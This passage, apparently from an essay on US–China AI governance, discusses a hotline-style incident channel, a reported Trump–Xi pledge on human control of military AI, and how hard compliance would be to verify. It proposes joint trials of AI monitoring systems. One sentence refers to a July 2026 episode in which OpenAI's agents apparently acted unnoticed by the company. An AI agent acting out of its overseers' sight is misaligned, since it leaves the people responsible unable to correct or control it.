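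War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement. They are more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but each side decides what to report. The incident channel would have helped in July 2026 only if OpenAI had noticed what its agents were doing and told the US government.

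Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

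A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be very hard to check. An inspector would have to know what happened inside a military command system during an operation. Even then, a person who approves every machine recommendation within a second is technically involved. Trump said he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

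The two governments also disagree about where AI rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in September (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

Technical work could begin before they settle this. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, which negotiators later built into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley recommends similar joint trials for AI, in much shorter cycles, to measure what a monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. If American and Chinese officials start to share methods for testing models, they could extend the exchange to network taps and power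 meters without either side opening a working data centre.
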